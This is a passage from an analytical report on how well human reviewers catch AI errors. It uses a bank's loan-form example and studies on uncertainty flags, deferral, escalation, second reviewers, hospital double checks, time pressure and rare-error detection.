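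A flag can also improve a decision without prompting any check. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in photographs. Each person chose a label alone, then chose again after seeing an AI's ranked suggestions. Half of them also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each suggestion. This half were right 57% of the time, against 52% for people who saw only the ranking. They had no second source to consult, so the probabilities must have helped them weigh the AI's suggestions against their own. But they would have done slightly better by always choosing the AI's first suggestion, which was right 59% of the time.

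Work on AI-written code suggests that token probabilities may be the wrong basis for a flag. Spatharioti and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and others in which highlighting the code that a programmer was most likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code that the model had been least likely to generate. This makes sense because a programmer can name a variable in many ways, and an unusual name will have a low probability without being a mistake.

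The bank could copy the idea by flagging the kinds of figures that its analysts have had to correct before. Such flags would reflect actual errors, but only errors that somebody found. If reviewers regularly miss guarantees in footnotes, the records will contain few such corrections, and the flags will miss those guarantees too.

### How many errors do the flags cover?

The experiments above differ in which outputs carried flags, and a calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong and 100 carry a flag. Reviewers check 90% of the flagged outputs and 10% of the others, so they check 90 of each, or 180 in total. When they check a wrong output, they find the error 80% of the time.

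| | Caught among flagged outputs | Caught among unflagged outputs | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags cover 30 of the 50 errors | 21.6 | 1.6 | 23.2 |
| Flags cover 5 of the 50 errors | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| No flags, 180 checks at random | | | 7.2 |

If the flags cover 30 errors, checking flagged outputs catches about three times as many errors as random checking for the same amount of work. If the flags cover only 5, it works no better than random checking, even though reviewers are responding to the flags as the designers hoped.

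The reason is that the flags fall on 10% of all outputs, and 5 errors are also 10% of the errors. Let E be the number of errors, d the chance that a check reveals one, a and b the shares of flagged and unflagged outputs that reviewers check, f the share of errors that carry flags, and g the share of all outputs that do. Compared with the same number of random checks, flags add

E × d × (a − b) × (f − g)

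catches. With 30 errors covered, this is 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16 more. As long as reviewers check flagged outputs more often than the rest, flags help at equal effort only when they cover a larger share of the errors than of the outputs. When they cover a smaller share, perhaps because the system is most confident about its typical mistakes, responding to the flags is worse than ignoring them.

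Reviewers may check fewer than 90% of flagged outputs, since only 15 of Spatharioti's 31 participants (48%) followed up when the first response was likely to be wrong. At 48%, the number of errors caught falls from 23 to 13, even with 30 errors covered. The chance d may also be lower for flagged outputs, because a system may flag a figure when the annual report is confusing, and the report may confuse the reviewer too.

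### When flags make the other outputs look safe

The comparison at equal effort leaves out the danger that reviewers may check less overall once they have flags. Suppose they used to check 40% of all outputs at random and caught 16 of the 50 errors. The bank then adds flags that cover 15 errors, three times as many as random flags would. Reviewers now check 90% of flagged outputs but only 10% of the others. They catch 13.6 errors, fewer than before, even though each check is more likely to find one.

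The bank could avoid this by keeping the number of checks at 400. Reviewers would still do 90 on flagged outputs and spread the remaining 310 over the unflagged ones. They would then catch about 20 errors, more than they did without flags. The number of errors caught therefore depends heavily on whether the bank uses the time flags save to check other outputs or to employ fewer reviewers.

It is uncertain how much flags suppress other checks in practice. An unflagged output is similar to an alarm that doesn't sound, and the best evidence that such silence reassures people comes from Skitka's and Lyell's experiments. Students working with alerts missed more of the problems that the software failed to announce than students working without alerts did.

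Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges. The first-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system, which would fit their lower stated willingness to use it. With impersonal hedges, the figure was 32.8%, about the same as with no hedges. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it. Their participants also saw only eight answers in about twenty minutes, half of them wrong, so they had little time to learn that an answer without a hedge was usually safe. A bank reviewer who works with flags for a year would have enough time to learn this.

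Flags on words also can't mark an omission such as the missing guarantee. The bank's system could attach a confidence score to the empty field, but it would probably give "no guarantee" a high score.

### Strong flags and weak flags

Engineers faced a version of this problem with alarms long before language models. If they set an alarm to miss almost nothing, most of its alerts are false. Operators then start to ignore it, or they check every alert and neglect their other work. One solution is a graded alarm, which gives different signals for likely and less likely problems.

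Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with ordinary on/off alarms. Participants responded to the alarms while doing another task, and some could cross-check alerts against the raw data. Cross-checking improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but it worsened performance on the other task only with the ordinary alarm. People did best overall when they had both a graded alarm and the raw data. Because the experiment observed cross-checks directly, it is closer to a reviewer's work than studies that record only whether people accepted an answer. But the participants were monitoring a simulated process for faults, and a graded flag on text helps only if its grades track the actual error rates.

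Grading flags by strength could help reviewers with limited time catch more errors. In the earlier example, suppose that 25 of the 100 flags are strong and cover 20 errors, while the other 75 are weak and cover 10. Checking every output with a strong flag takes 25 checks and catches 16 errors, while checking every output with a weak flag takes 75 checks and catches 8. If all 100 flags looked the same, a reviewer with time for only 25 checks would catch about 6 errors.

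Users also seem to want flags ordered by importance. In interviews for *U-Lens* (2026), a project on uncertainty in long AI answers, participants preferred flags that put the important doubts first and gave details on request. They did not treat every flag as something to look up. One said a doubtful point could stay unresolved if it didn't much affect the meaning. The bank's reviewer could reasonably ignore a doubtful spelling of a subsidiary's name, but a weak flag on total debt may deserve a check because so much depends on the figure.

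Before it relies on flags, the bank has to find out what share of errors they cover. Errors that staff plant by hand are badly suited to this, because if someone changes 56.3 to 41.8 after the system has finished, the form still carries the confidence score for 56.3. The bank needs errors the system made itself, with the scores it gave them at the time. It could verify a random sample of 1,000 figures, flagged or not, which would turn up about 20 errors at an error rate of 2%. If 12 of the 20 carried flags, the coverage would be 60%, with a Wilson interval from 39% to 78%. That range is wide, but if only 10% of all figures carry flags, even 39% is far above the 10% expected by chance.

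## When do reviewers escalate, and does a second reviewer catch the error?

An uncertain case can get a more careful human decision in two ways. The system can withhold its answer and send the case to a person, or a reviewer can refer a case to someone else when she doesn't want to decide it herself. At the bank, the system could leave total debt blank for the reviewer to fill in, or the reviewer could send the form to the senior credit analyst. Both routes work only if the right cases are handed over and the recipient handles them better than the sender would have.

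### How a system chooses cases to hand over

Selective prediction means that an AI system answers only when it is confident enough. The model gives each case a confidence score, and the designers set a threshold using old cases with known answers. If the score is below the threshold, the system withholds its answer and a person decides. A higher threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but gives people more work.

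Learning to defer also takes into account how well the person would do. The designers estimate this from past human decisions, and the system hands over a case when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. In this invented example, selective prediction uses a threshold of 90%:

| Debt figure | AI's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
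|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a badly scanned table | 70% | 95% | Hands over | Hands over |
| Under unusual accounting rules | 70% | 60% | Hands over | Keeps |
| Beside last year's figure | 95% | 99% | Keeps | Hands over |

The methods disagree about the accounting rules because the AI's confidence is low and the reviewer is even less likely to know the answer. They also disagree about the two-year table, where the AI's confidence is fairly high but the reviewer is more likely to be right. A gain of four percentage points may not be worth her time, so designers usually limit how many cases the system can hand over. Like uncertainty flags, either method can miss an error that the AI makes with high confidence.

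The benefit depends on how accurate people are on the cases they receive. Suppose 20 of the bank's 1,000 figures are wrong, and the system hands over 100, including 12 of the wrong ones. Eight errors remain among the figures it keeps. If people get 99% of the handed-over figures right, the total falls to nine errors. If these figures are harder than usual and people get only 90% right, the total is 18, hardly better than the 20 errors from using the AI alone.

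Designers often estimate this benefit by combining the AI's answers with earlier labels from people who didn't know an AI was involved. The designers assume that people would decide the same way after an AI had declined to answer.

### What people do when the AI defers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether each contained an animal. Their system deferred to a human when the model's score fell within a middle range, chosen to maximise expected accuracy while deferring about 1% of images. They estimated that this would cut a month's human labelling from about 302 hours to at most three.

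They then showed 80 deferred images to 198 online participants and varied the message accompanying each image. The figures in the table are estimates derived from the published averages.

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred helped a little. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message to mean the image was hard and so concentrated more, but the researchers did not measure time or effort.

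Showing the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy. When they saw only a prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other messages. However, the researchers had picked the images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while it was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. At that rate, the gains from right predictions would nearly offset the losses from wrong ones, leaving a net loss of less than one percentage point.

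People also did worse on the images that the AI got wrong, which is a bigger problem for deferral. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Individual volunteers had labelled the wider collection with about 96% accuracy, but that figure was a poor guide to how people would do on the 1% of images that a person would have to judge.

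The system in this experiment either answered or deferred on a whole image, but with the bank's form, a system might defer on only one of many fields. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated fictionalised versions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition needed its own treatment.

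Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with an AI. A random half of the clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three conditions, including wrong scores. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and also withheld a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld scores were right. Real systems are unlikely to choose which scores to withhold this accurately.

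| On the conditions the AI would get wrong | Right treatment decision | Omitted a needed treatment | Gave an unneeded treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

(The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each column, so the columns don't fit together exactly.)

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians omitted needed treatments as often as if they had seen the wrong scores. They had even ticked a box confirming that a deferred condition could be either present or absent in the AI's assessment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took deferral to mean the condition was absent, or that the visible scores drew their attention to the other conditions. Either could happen at the bank. If the system fills in twenty fields and defers on guarantees, a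 reviewer may treat the blank as "no guarantee" and never look for the footnote.

The comparison with unaided work is imperfect, because the cases without AI always came first and clinicians may have been more tired later. But assignment to the two AI groups was random, and these groups had almost identical rates of omitted treatment. Experience with decision-support tools may help, since omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one at work and by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference in omissions for significance.

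### Which cases should the AI decide alone?

If people do worse than the AI on some cases and better on others, an organisation could split the work between them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows where to make the split for a fact-checking task. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability, x, that it was true, derived from GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

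The researchers measured V(x), the share of answers that people got right when they saw a given probability. An AI deciding alone would be right with probability x if it answered "true" and 1 − x if it answered "false". To maximise accuracy, the AI should therefore decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 50% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and people decide the rest.

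The researchers tested this policy and several others on about 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | No | 68.9% |
| People decide every statement | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%. Splitting the work was slightly more accurate, and when people saw the AI's probability, it cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero.

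Seeing the probability barely helped people with the cases they received, presumably because a probability near 50% contains little information. It didn't hurt them either, unlike the wrong predictions in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. When the AI is unsure, "52% likely to be true" makes that obvious, but "no animal present" can still mislead someone.

The bank should be careful about copying this split, because no reviewer sees the AI's confident errors. If the system copies last year's debt with 99% confidence, the figure goes straight to the loan decision. The fact-checking policy also treats every mistake as equally costly and maximises accuracy, which is a poor goal when errors are rare and expensive. The method can use other goals, but the bank would have to estimate the cost of each kind of mistake.

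People also add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. But this policy would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They did not run a new experiment with people, and instead assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from the older one.

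### When a reviewer passes a case on

A reviewer who considers escalating has to judge her own chances of being right. Let h be the chance that she decides correctly, s the chance that the senior analyst would, L the loss from a wrong decision, and k the cost of the analyst's time. Escalation is worthwhile when

(s − h) × L > k

Suppose that the analyst would be right 90% of the time and needs 15 minutes, and that a mistake is as bad as losing 100 minutes. If the reviewer's real chance of being right is 70%, escalating prevents an average loss of 20 minutes, which is more than the 15 the analyst needs, so she should escalate. But if she believes her chance is 80%, she expects to prevent a loss of only 10 minutes and keeps the case.

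People do seem to overrate their own judgement in this way. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, 16% of the statements people called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true. The gap between confidence and accuracy was especially large among people who had not consulted an outside source. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, attributed a similar pattern to underconfidence in the AI.

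Overconfidence would also make people escalate too little, since a reviewer who feels certain sees no reason to pass a case on. This is an inference, because the fact-checkers could not pass a statement on to someone else. A reviewer could also escalate too much, because doing so protects her from blame and the extra work falls to the senior analyst.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) comes closer to observing the decision. In three experiments, online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI's recommendation. In the first two, with 428 and 516 participants, some people also saw a second opinion on every review. Those people accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations than the others but rejected more correct ones. In the first experiment, second opinions did not significantly change overall accuracy, and people who saw them took longer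 to decide. The effects were similar whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from another person or from another AI.

The second opinions often disagreed with the AI when it was right, and Lu and colleagues think this made the opinions less helpful. This would be a bigger problem at the bank in the earlier example, where about three quarters of the figures the careful reviewer rejected were correct.

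The third experiment let some of its 336 participants request a second opinion. Results for everyone with this option resembled those of the earlier experiments, except that decisions took no longer. Participants who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong recommendations than similar people who never saw second opinions, without rejecting more correct ones. But this happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. Because these participants chose to ask, they may also have differed from the comparison group in ways that the researchers could not match.

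A reviewer who asks for advice still makes the decision, so asking is not the same as escalating. In the animal, hospital and fact-checking experiments, the system or the researchers chose which cases people received. None of these experiments measured how often reviewers hand a decision to someone else when the AI is wrong, or whether that person then finds the error. Jabbour and colleagues' results show that even an AI's well-chosen deferrals can increase one kind of mistake, although they cite a 2026 article that calls deferral to humans a "first-class safety mechanism".

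The bank could measure escalation with seeded errors. If the reviewer rejects a share r of the errors herself, escalates a share e, and the analyst catches a share q of those she receives, then

total catch rate = r + e × q

If r is 50%, e is 20% and q is 70%, the review catches 64% of the errors. Counting every escalated error as caught would give 70%. As with rejections, the bank would also need to count the correct figures that the reviewer escalates.

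### How much can a second reviewer add?

Instead of waiting for someone to escalate, the bank could have two people review every form. Suppose that each reviewer misses 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the pair catches 84%. But reviewers often miss the same errors. If each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

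A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. For m = 0.4, the results are:

| Correlation | Both miss | Pair catches | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 77% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 70% | 24% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

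With a correlation of 0.3, a second reviewer who catches 60% of errors overall catches only 42% of those the first reviewer missed.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never confer, because some errors are harder to spot than others. In Beck's emissions experiment, annotators missed about 18% of digit errors and 69% of errors that required the annotation rules. If a batch had equal numbers of each type, and two reviewers missed errors independently within each type, both would miss about 3% of the digit errors and 48% of the rule errors, or 25% overall. Multiplying their average miss rates would give only 19%. This difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of about 0.26, so 0.3 is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

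Showing two reviewers the same AI output can make their errors more correlated. If both see the wrong figure of 41.8 million on the form and it looks plausible to one, it will probably look plausible to the other. When a wrong animal prediction lowers everybody's accuracy, as it did in the Serengeti experiment, a second person who sees the prediction gives less protection than one who looks at the image without it.

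A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can reject a figure, and each independently rejects 5% of correct figures, together they reject nearly 10% of them.

### Knowing that somebody else will look

People may also check less carefully because a colleague is checking too. This is an example of social loafing, or putting less effort into a task when it is shared. Cymek (2024) tested for it in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using simulated mammograms. Participants searched blurred images for a letter E, using the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time, so the computer recorded where they looked and for how long. Only 10% of the 320 images contained the letter.

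In the first experiment, each of 60 people inspected images alone, as the first of two inspectors, or as the second. Nobody saw a partner's marks, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining people's results. People who believed they had a partner searched as much of each image, and for as long, as those working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, though only 3.0 over all 320 images, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

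Partners' misses were close to independent. The pairs found 71% of targets, and given the partners' individual rates, they would have found about 73% if their misses were independent. The same calculation gives about 64% with the solo inspectors' rate, because people in the pair conditions happened to find somewhat more targets individually. Near-independence makes sense if people mostly missed targets through lapses in a hurried search. Reviewers who miss errors because they don't know an accounting rule would probably miss the same ones much more often.

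In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks identified every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for solo inspectors. In the last quarter, second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, and solo inspectors found 3.2. Seeing a partner's reliable work therefore did little measurable harm, though groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

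Cymek describes two other experiments with worse results. In one, people had other tasks to do at the same time, and second checkers checked much less when they could see that the first had been highly reliable. In the other, people looked for errors in a document that somebody had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was very reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. The document task is the closest to the bank's, and it suggests that an excellent first reviewer could make the second less useful.

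*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), an earlier paper by Cymek, reports a more serious failure. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other work, either alone or with a partner who monitored it at the same time. Those who expected to be judged only as a team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

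The drop in individual effort may not fully explain this. Two partners who each caught a quarter fewer failures, working independently, would still have caught more between them than one person alone, unless people working alone caught nearly 90% of the failures. The partners may also have skipped the same checks, perhaps when their other tasks were busiest. The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance, and pairs then did better than people working alone. Skitka's pairs of students in the flight simulator also made as many errors as students working alone.

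A person reviewing AI output is already a second inspector, with the AI as the first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first. The researchers scripted the robot's marks to correctly identify 91 of the 96 defects, with all five misses in the last quarter of the session.

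Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone, although both groups searched about the same amount of each board for about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot looked without paying full attention, like some of the students in the spacecraft simulation. The evidence is modest because there were only five defects and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test.

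The robot would still have helped. Students alone found about 80% of all the defects, while the robot's marks plus the 3.3 defects that people added would cover about 98%, provided that people kept the correct marks. If the first inspector is good enough, a pair can find more defects than the second inspector would alone, even if working in the pair makes the second much less attentive.

### Double checks in hospitals

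Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. The evidence that this prevents errors is weak. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey study, cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a drop of 29%. If the second nurse had caught 60% of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 1.2.

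The drop may be small partly because the second check often isn't done properly. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies comparing double and single checks had not defined or investigated how well nurses followed the independent-check procedure. Their results therefore can't show whether the second check was ineffective or simply wasn't carried out.

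*Opioid Room of Horrors* directly recorded which steps of a double check hospital staff completed in a simulation of giving opioid medicines. Staff completed a median of only one of the seven steps. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did, and fewer than 30% completed any one of the others. The simulation also contained planted hazards. Only 55% of participants noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record.

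Incomplete checks can let through as many errors as correlated misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the errors on the forms they check, independently of each other. The second signs every form but checks only half, so the signatures don't show which forms she skipped. She catches 30% of the errors the first reviewer missed, and the pair misses 28% of all errors (0.4 × 0.7) instead of the 16% it would miss if she checked every form.

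*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, similarly notes that what nurses record as a double check in hospital records may be an independent verification or a "primed" confirmation of an answer they already expect. The review also lists reasons for skipping the check: interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. The bank could measure what its second reviewer contributes by planting errors in forms the first reviewer has already approved and counting how many the second reviewer finds.

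## What do time pressure and rare errors do to detection?

Nurses who skip double checks often cite heavy workloads, and a heavy enough workload limits any review. Suppose the bank's reviewer has 400 figures to get through in an eight-hour day, and checking one against the annual report takes three minutes. She can check at most 160 of them, so if she picks them at random, these checks will catch on average no more than 40% of the errors. Time pressure may also make her more likely to believe the AI. Because nearly all the figures are right, she may stop expecting errors.

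### Ten seconds to estimate tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on the 28 pathology experts described earlier, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In both rounds, one with the AI and one without, the experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
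|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those consultations | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average weight on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved the average estimate but made experts slightly worse at judging whether a sample was above or below 25% tumour cells, the threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong.

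The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, though both claims are uncertain. There were only 19 cases in 280 (Wilson interval about 4% to 10%), so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency. The time limit also made the experts' unaided estimates worse. If each image had the same limit in both rounds, as the design suggests, the experts may have had fewer correct judgements to abandon under time pressure.

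The evidence on severity is even weaker. The errors of 19.4 and 27.8 points are each averages of 19 cases, which varied widely. If we treat the cases as independent, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could well be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues present these figures as description and did not test them.

They did test the change in weight, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.017). A regression gives a similar result. It models the expert's final estimate as

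final = constant + a × own estimate + b × AI's estimate

Without a time limit, experts gave their own estimate a weight of 0.57 and the AI's a weight of 0.41. With the limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. This shift is small in practice. If the AI's estimate is 20 points above the expert's own, the shift brings the final answer only 1.4 points closer to the AI's. Each step up a four-level scale of professional experience, from under 5 years to over 15, was associated with a 0.06 lower weight on the AI's estimate, a difference about as large as the one between the timed and untimed conditions.

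Giving the AI more weight in a hurry may even be sensible. When two estimates have independent errors, the best weight for the AI's estimate is

own error² / (own error² + AI error²)

Suppose the AI's typical error is 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried expert's. The best weight to give the AI is then 0.50 without a time limit. When the limit raises the expert's error to 15.3 points, the best weight rises to 0.56, the same increase as in the experiment. This is only an illustration, because the AI's real accuracy varied greatly between images. But it shows that a hurried reviewer can be right, on average, to rely more on the AI and still let more of its errors through.

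### More reliance in a hurry, or less?

Rice, Hughes and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation when time was short (*Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure*). In research of this kind, people look for targets from a simulated drone with an automated aid. Relying on the aid under time pressure improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

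Time pressure can correct under-reliance on an automated aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it would have alone.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had participants screen X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds each, some with an automated aid and some without. Time pressure never improved performance, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid offset the harm from hurrying only when its advice came after the person's own assessment.

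Rosbach and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. But Rieger and Manzey's conclusions are about performance, and people can perform badly by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. So their result conflicts more clearly with the claim that time pressure improves performance than with the claim that it increases reliance.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. Some participants had an AI that recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Participants under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds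 for each alien, though they could still answer after it reached zero. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people adopted.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. When the AI's recommendation appeared with the question, over-reliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that was not significant. But people who had worked with the clocks kept up their faster pace after the clocks disappeared, so the comparison was not a clean one. (This also suggests that a reviewer's habits from a busy week could last into a quiet one.)

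The researchers ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people worked either with clocks throughout or without them. This time, people who saw the recommendation with the question over-relied on it significantly more under time pressure (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, they also over-relied on it more than people who had to answer before seeing it, but that difference was not significant without the clocks.

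This is good evidence that time pressure makes people accept more of an AI's faulty advice, but the advice was often only slightly faulty. About half of the recommendations that counted towards over-reliance were medicines that would have worked. Someone short of time could reasonably settle for one of these, whereas last year's debt figure is no use to the bank. Among the groups with AI, accuracy did not differ significantly between those with a clock and those without.

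Two other studies suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on when it occurs in the decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues studied people who answered before seeing the AI's answer, and found that time pressure raised or lowered their reliance on the AI depending on the task and on when in the process the pressure began. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people predict students' performance with an AI's help. Those given more time moved further from the AI's suggestion towards their own knowledge.

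### What a time limit takes away

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a time limit can interfere with different parts of a review. A reviewer who has no time to open a second source has nothing to compare the AI's figure with and will usually accept it. In the earlier example, reviewers opened the annual report for 40% of wrong figures and caught 25% of the errors by checking. If a deadline cuts that 40% to 20%, they catch about 13% by checking.

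If the time limit instead cuts short the reviewer's own judgement, her answer is less reliable and she has good reason to give the AI's more weight. This explanation fits Rosbach's pathologists, and probably the drone experiments too.

The time limit could also start only after she has reached her own answer and seen the AI's. With little time to compare them, she may keep her own answer, and so rely less on the AI's advice even when it is correct. This could explain why Cao and colleagues found effects in both directions, though it is a guess about what people were doing. It doesn't explain everything, since advice that came after their own assessment did help Rieger and Manzey's hurried participants, who presumably still had time to use it.

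None of these experiments reproduces the bank's problem exactly. The tissue image, the luggage X-ray and the rules for treating aliens were already on the screen, so the time limit could make people look at the evidence more briefly but could not stop them from opening it. A three-minute check of a separate source is much easier to skip, so time pressure could have a larger effect on the bank's reviews than these experiments suggest. The bank would have to measure that effect with its own seeded errors on busy days. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown may not imitate well.

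### When nearly every output is right

In most of the experiments described so far, between an eighth and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. Real systems can have much lower error rates. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, which found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. These rates are low enough for a reader to overlook any single error, but the errors add up when a hospital produces many summaries.

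People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues cite evidence from radiology, airport baggage screening, and search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues from 2005 and 2007. They also reanalyse an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. All the students began with two blocks of images in which half the cells were cancerous. One group then classified twelve blocks in which 10% were cancerous, and the other group classified twelve in which 90% were. The researchers told the students these percentages beforehand and gave no feedback during the main task.

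When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Fatigue can't be the main reason, because the other group worked just as long but wrongly called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous. The students had no AI help, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in a machine.

### Why a sensible reviewer misses rare errors

Signal detection theory explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) notes that, under the theory, a person's ability to detect a target does not depend on how common the target is, but the threshold that gives the most correct decisions does.

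Let p be the share of figures that are wrong. On the scale used earlier, where zero means no leaning either way, the best threshold is

threshold = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The catch rate is then the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d′/2 − threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share below −d′/2 − threshold.

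If half the figures are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct figure, the best threshold for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 is zero. She then catches 84% of the errors, the share of the standard normal curve below 1. If 2% of the figures are wrong, the odds that a figure is right are 49 to 1. The best threshold rises to ln(49)/2, or 1.95, and she catches about 17% of the errors, the share of the curve below −0.95.

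| Share of figures wrong | Cost of a miss | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 figures | False alarms per 1,000 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 16% | 79 | 79 |
| 2% | Same as a false alarm | 17% | 0.2% | 17 | 2 |
| 2% | 49 times a false alarm | 84% | 16% | 3 | 156 |

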